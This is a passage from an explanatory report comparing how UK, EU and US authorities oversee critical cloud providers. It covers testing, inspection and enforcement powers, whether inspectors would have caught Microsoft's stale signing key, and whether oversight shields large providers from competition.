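Client-side encryption is the only remedy in the table that would have protected the text of messages while leaving them in Microsoft's cloud. Most offices would also find it the hardest to use day to day, so it might suit an ambassador's most sensitive correspondence better than a whole department's mail.

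### Britain's rules for critical providers

Customers can't inspect or repair a provider's identity system, so governments have begun to do some of the checking. According to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, the Treasury designated companies belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties from 13 July 2026. The Treasury can designate a company only if a failure of its services could threaten the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it. The Next Web's *The UK just declared Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle ‘critical’* (2026) reports that the Treasury found that two thirds of UK firms rely on the same four clouds.

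The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (part of the Bank) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) share the oversight. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) limits their role to the resilience of services for UK financial firms. The regulators don't license the providers or supervise the rest of their business.

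Regulators have broad legal powers over providers, which the Bank of England (2024) sets out in a companion document on its approach. They can demand information from a provider and its sister companies, commission reports by outside experts and examine one subject in depth, sometimes on site. They can also direct a provider to do something or stop doing it, and can censure it publicly if it breaks the rules.

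The required tests are mainly about continuity. Each provider must set the longest disruption it considers tolerable for a critical service and test at least once a year whether it can stay within that limit. The test must assume that the disruption has already happened rather than concentrate on preventing it. The scenarios must sometimes include stolen or altered data, a ransomware attack or a malicious insider. Every two years the provider must rehearse its response with a sample of its customers.

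The rules cover break-ins. Providers must have controls that make cyber incidents less likely, watch for unusual activity and repair flaws promptly. They must also report any incident that seriously threatens the confidentiality of customers' data, even if every service keeps running. If someone used forged tokens to steal banks' mail, the provider would therefore have to tell both the regulators and the affected banks.

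For near misses, a provider only has to include combined figures in its yearly self-assessment, unless serious harm is likely soon. A flaw like CosmosEscape, which researchers reported before anyone is known to have misused it, might count as a near miss. If so, banks might still not learn about it for months, though the regulators can ask for details at any time.

The Bank also points out that shared responsibility does not account for what happens when a provider's failure harms hundreds of customers at once. It says concentration can sometimes make firms more resilient, and does not regard it as bad in itself.

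The first self-assessments were due in October 2026. The first scenario tests and joint exercises are due by July 2027, so there is little evidence yet of what the regime achieves.

### The European Union's list

The EU has a similar law for finance, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the EU's three financial supervisors chose the critical providers by collecting registers of technology contracts from financial firms and assessing how important and how replaceable each supplier was. The list of 18 November 2025 has 19 companies, including cloud, data-centre and network providers and makers of specialised financial technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025).

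DORA covers penetration more explicitly than the British tests do. *Article 33, Tasks Of The Lead Overseer, Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* requires supervisors to assess the physical security of a provider's buildings and how well it protects the confidentiality and integrity of data. The law's text on EUR-Lex allows them to demand documents, question staff and inspect any business premises.

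Supervisors can recommend that a provider fix something, but they can't order it to. Their recommendations may cover patches, updates and encryption, according to a guide by the European Supervisory Authorities (2025). The provider has 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain why it won't. If the explanation isn't good enough, the supervisors normally name the provider publicly. The recommendations stay confidential, though supervisors tell banks about the risks behind them.

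Fines apply only when a provider withholds information, resists an investigation or fails to report on its repairs. They can reach 1 per cent of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover per day for up to six months, or about half a per cent of a year's turnover. Based on AWS's sales in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum would be about $5 million a day, or some $900 million in all.

Location also limits supervisors, who can inspect premises outside the EU only if the provider consents and the other country doesn't object. If they can't inspect, they have to judge from documents and take the lack of an inspection into account in their recommendations. This could matter a great deal for an American provider whose identity engineers work in the United States.

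The process is also slow. Supervisors have three months after an inspection to issue recommendations, the provider has two months to reply, and the guide allows three to six months for simple repairs and up to two years for complex ones. A simple repair could therefore take eight to eleven months from the end of the inspection. This pace may be acceptable for redesigning a system with one master key, but it is too slow for a flaw that attackers can exploit within days.

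### The American review board

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated Storm-0558, worked differently from both European regimes. Barnabi's *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump* explains that the board was modelled on the agency that investigates American transport accidents. It examined particular incidents after they happened and published its findings, but could only recommend changes.

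In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of its advisory committees, including the Board's (The Record, *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*). The department said it wanted to stop the misuse of resources. Cybersecurity Dive noted that the order ended memberships and left the Board's future role uncertain.

The Board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese hackers who broke into nine American telecommunications companies. In May 2025 the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2025) published a letter complaining that the dismissals had "effectively terminated" the inquiry and deprived the public of a fuller account.

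| | United Kingdom | European Union | US Board, until 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Documents, staff and premises; outside experts' reports | Documents, staff and premises; outside the EU only with consent | Interviews and documents after an incident |
| Test | Yearly scenario tests by the provider, and more on request | Reviews the provider's own security tests | None |
| Order | The provider to act or to stop | Banks to stop using a service, as a last resort | Nothing |
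| Main concern | Continuity, with some duties on break-ins | Continuity and protection of data | Break-ins |
| What the public learns | Public censure of rule-breakers | Names of providers that refuse without good reason | Full reports |

The Board had the weakest powers of the three, but it was the only one whose main output was a detailed public account. Other providers and researchers could learn from its list of eight safeguards. Banks will receive British providers' test results and edited self-assessments, but a hospital or a charity on the same cloud has no right to them.

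### Would inspectors have found the old key?

An inspector who asked Microsoft in 2022 for a list of its signing keys and their dates would have found one from 2016 that should have been retired. But a financial regulator might well not have asked, because the key belonged to Microsoft's consumer identity system, which was supposed to be separate from banks' email.

British rules require a provider to map everything that a critical service depends on and look for single points of failure. Microsoft's engineers didn't realise that business mail accepted the consumer key, so a map made in good faith would probably have left it out. An attacker could find a mistake like this by trying forged tokens against the live service, and so could a tester hired by the provider. Regulators would learn more by asking for that test than by reading the map.

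Public oversight can help customers who are outside its scope. If a regulator persuades a provider to divide its signing keys to protect banks, a bakery that uses the same identity service benefits too. But oversight does almost nothing about weak passwords and forgotten roles, because each financial firm remains responsible for its own settings. It is therefore more likely to limit how far a breach spreads and reduce the chance of a mass compromise than to make the typical organisation harder to break into.

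### Does oversight protect large providers from competition?

Critics of regulation argue that it favours the companies it is meant to restrain. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year whatever the provider's size. That is about 0.01 per cent of AWS's annual sales at their current rate, but 5 per cent of the sales of a rival that sells $400 million a year. Official scrutiny may also reassure cautious buyers. DORA lets a provider apply to be designated as critical, which suggests lawmakers expected some companies to want this status. Google Cloud, commenting on the British designation, said the regime could increase trust.

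But these duties fall only on designated companies, so a small rival has no compliance costs until it becomes important enough to be designated. The FCA also states that designation is not the same as authorisation, though a bank's purchasing department may not distinguish between the two. British rules help competitors a little, because they require a critical provider to support customers who move away and to return their data in an accessible format. They don't require it to hand over its own technology beyond what an orderly exit needs, so customers would still have to rewrite programs that depend on it.

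The cost argument is therefore weak for these two regimes, but the reassurance argument is harder to dismiss. Banks also must investigate every supplier themselves, whether or not it is designated, and may find it easier to defend choosing a famous one.

Market power also limits what regulators can do. European authorities may order banks to stop using a dangerous service, but a bank that needs two years to move its payment system can't obey quickly without shutting the system down, and the providers know this. Until customers can leave more easily, regulators will have to rely mostly on persuasion, publicity and, in Britain, direct orders to the provider.
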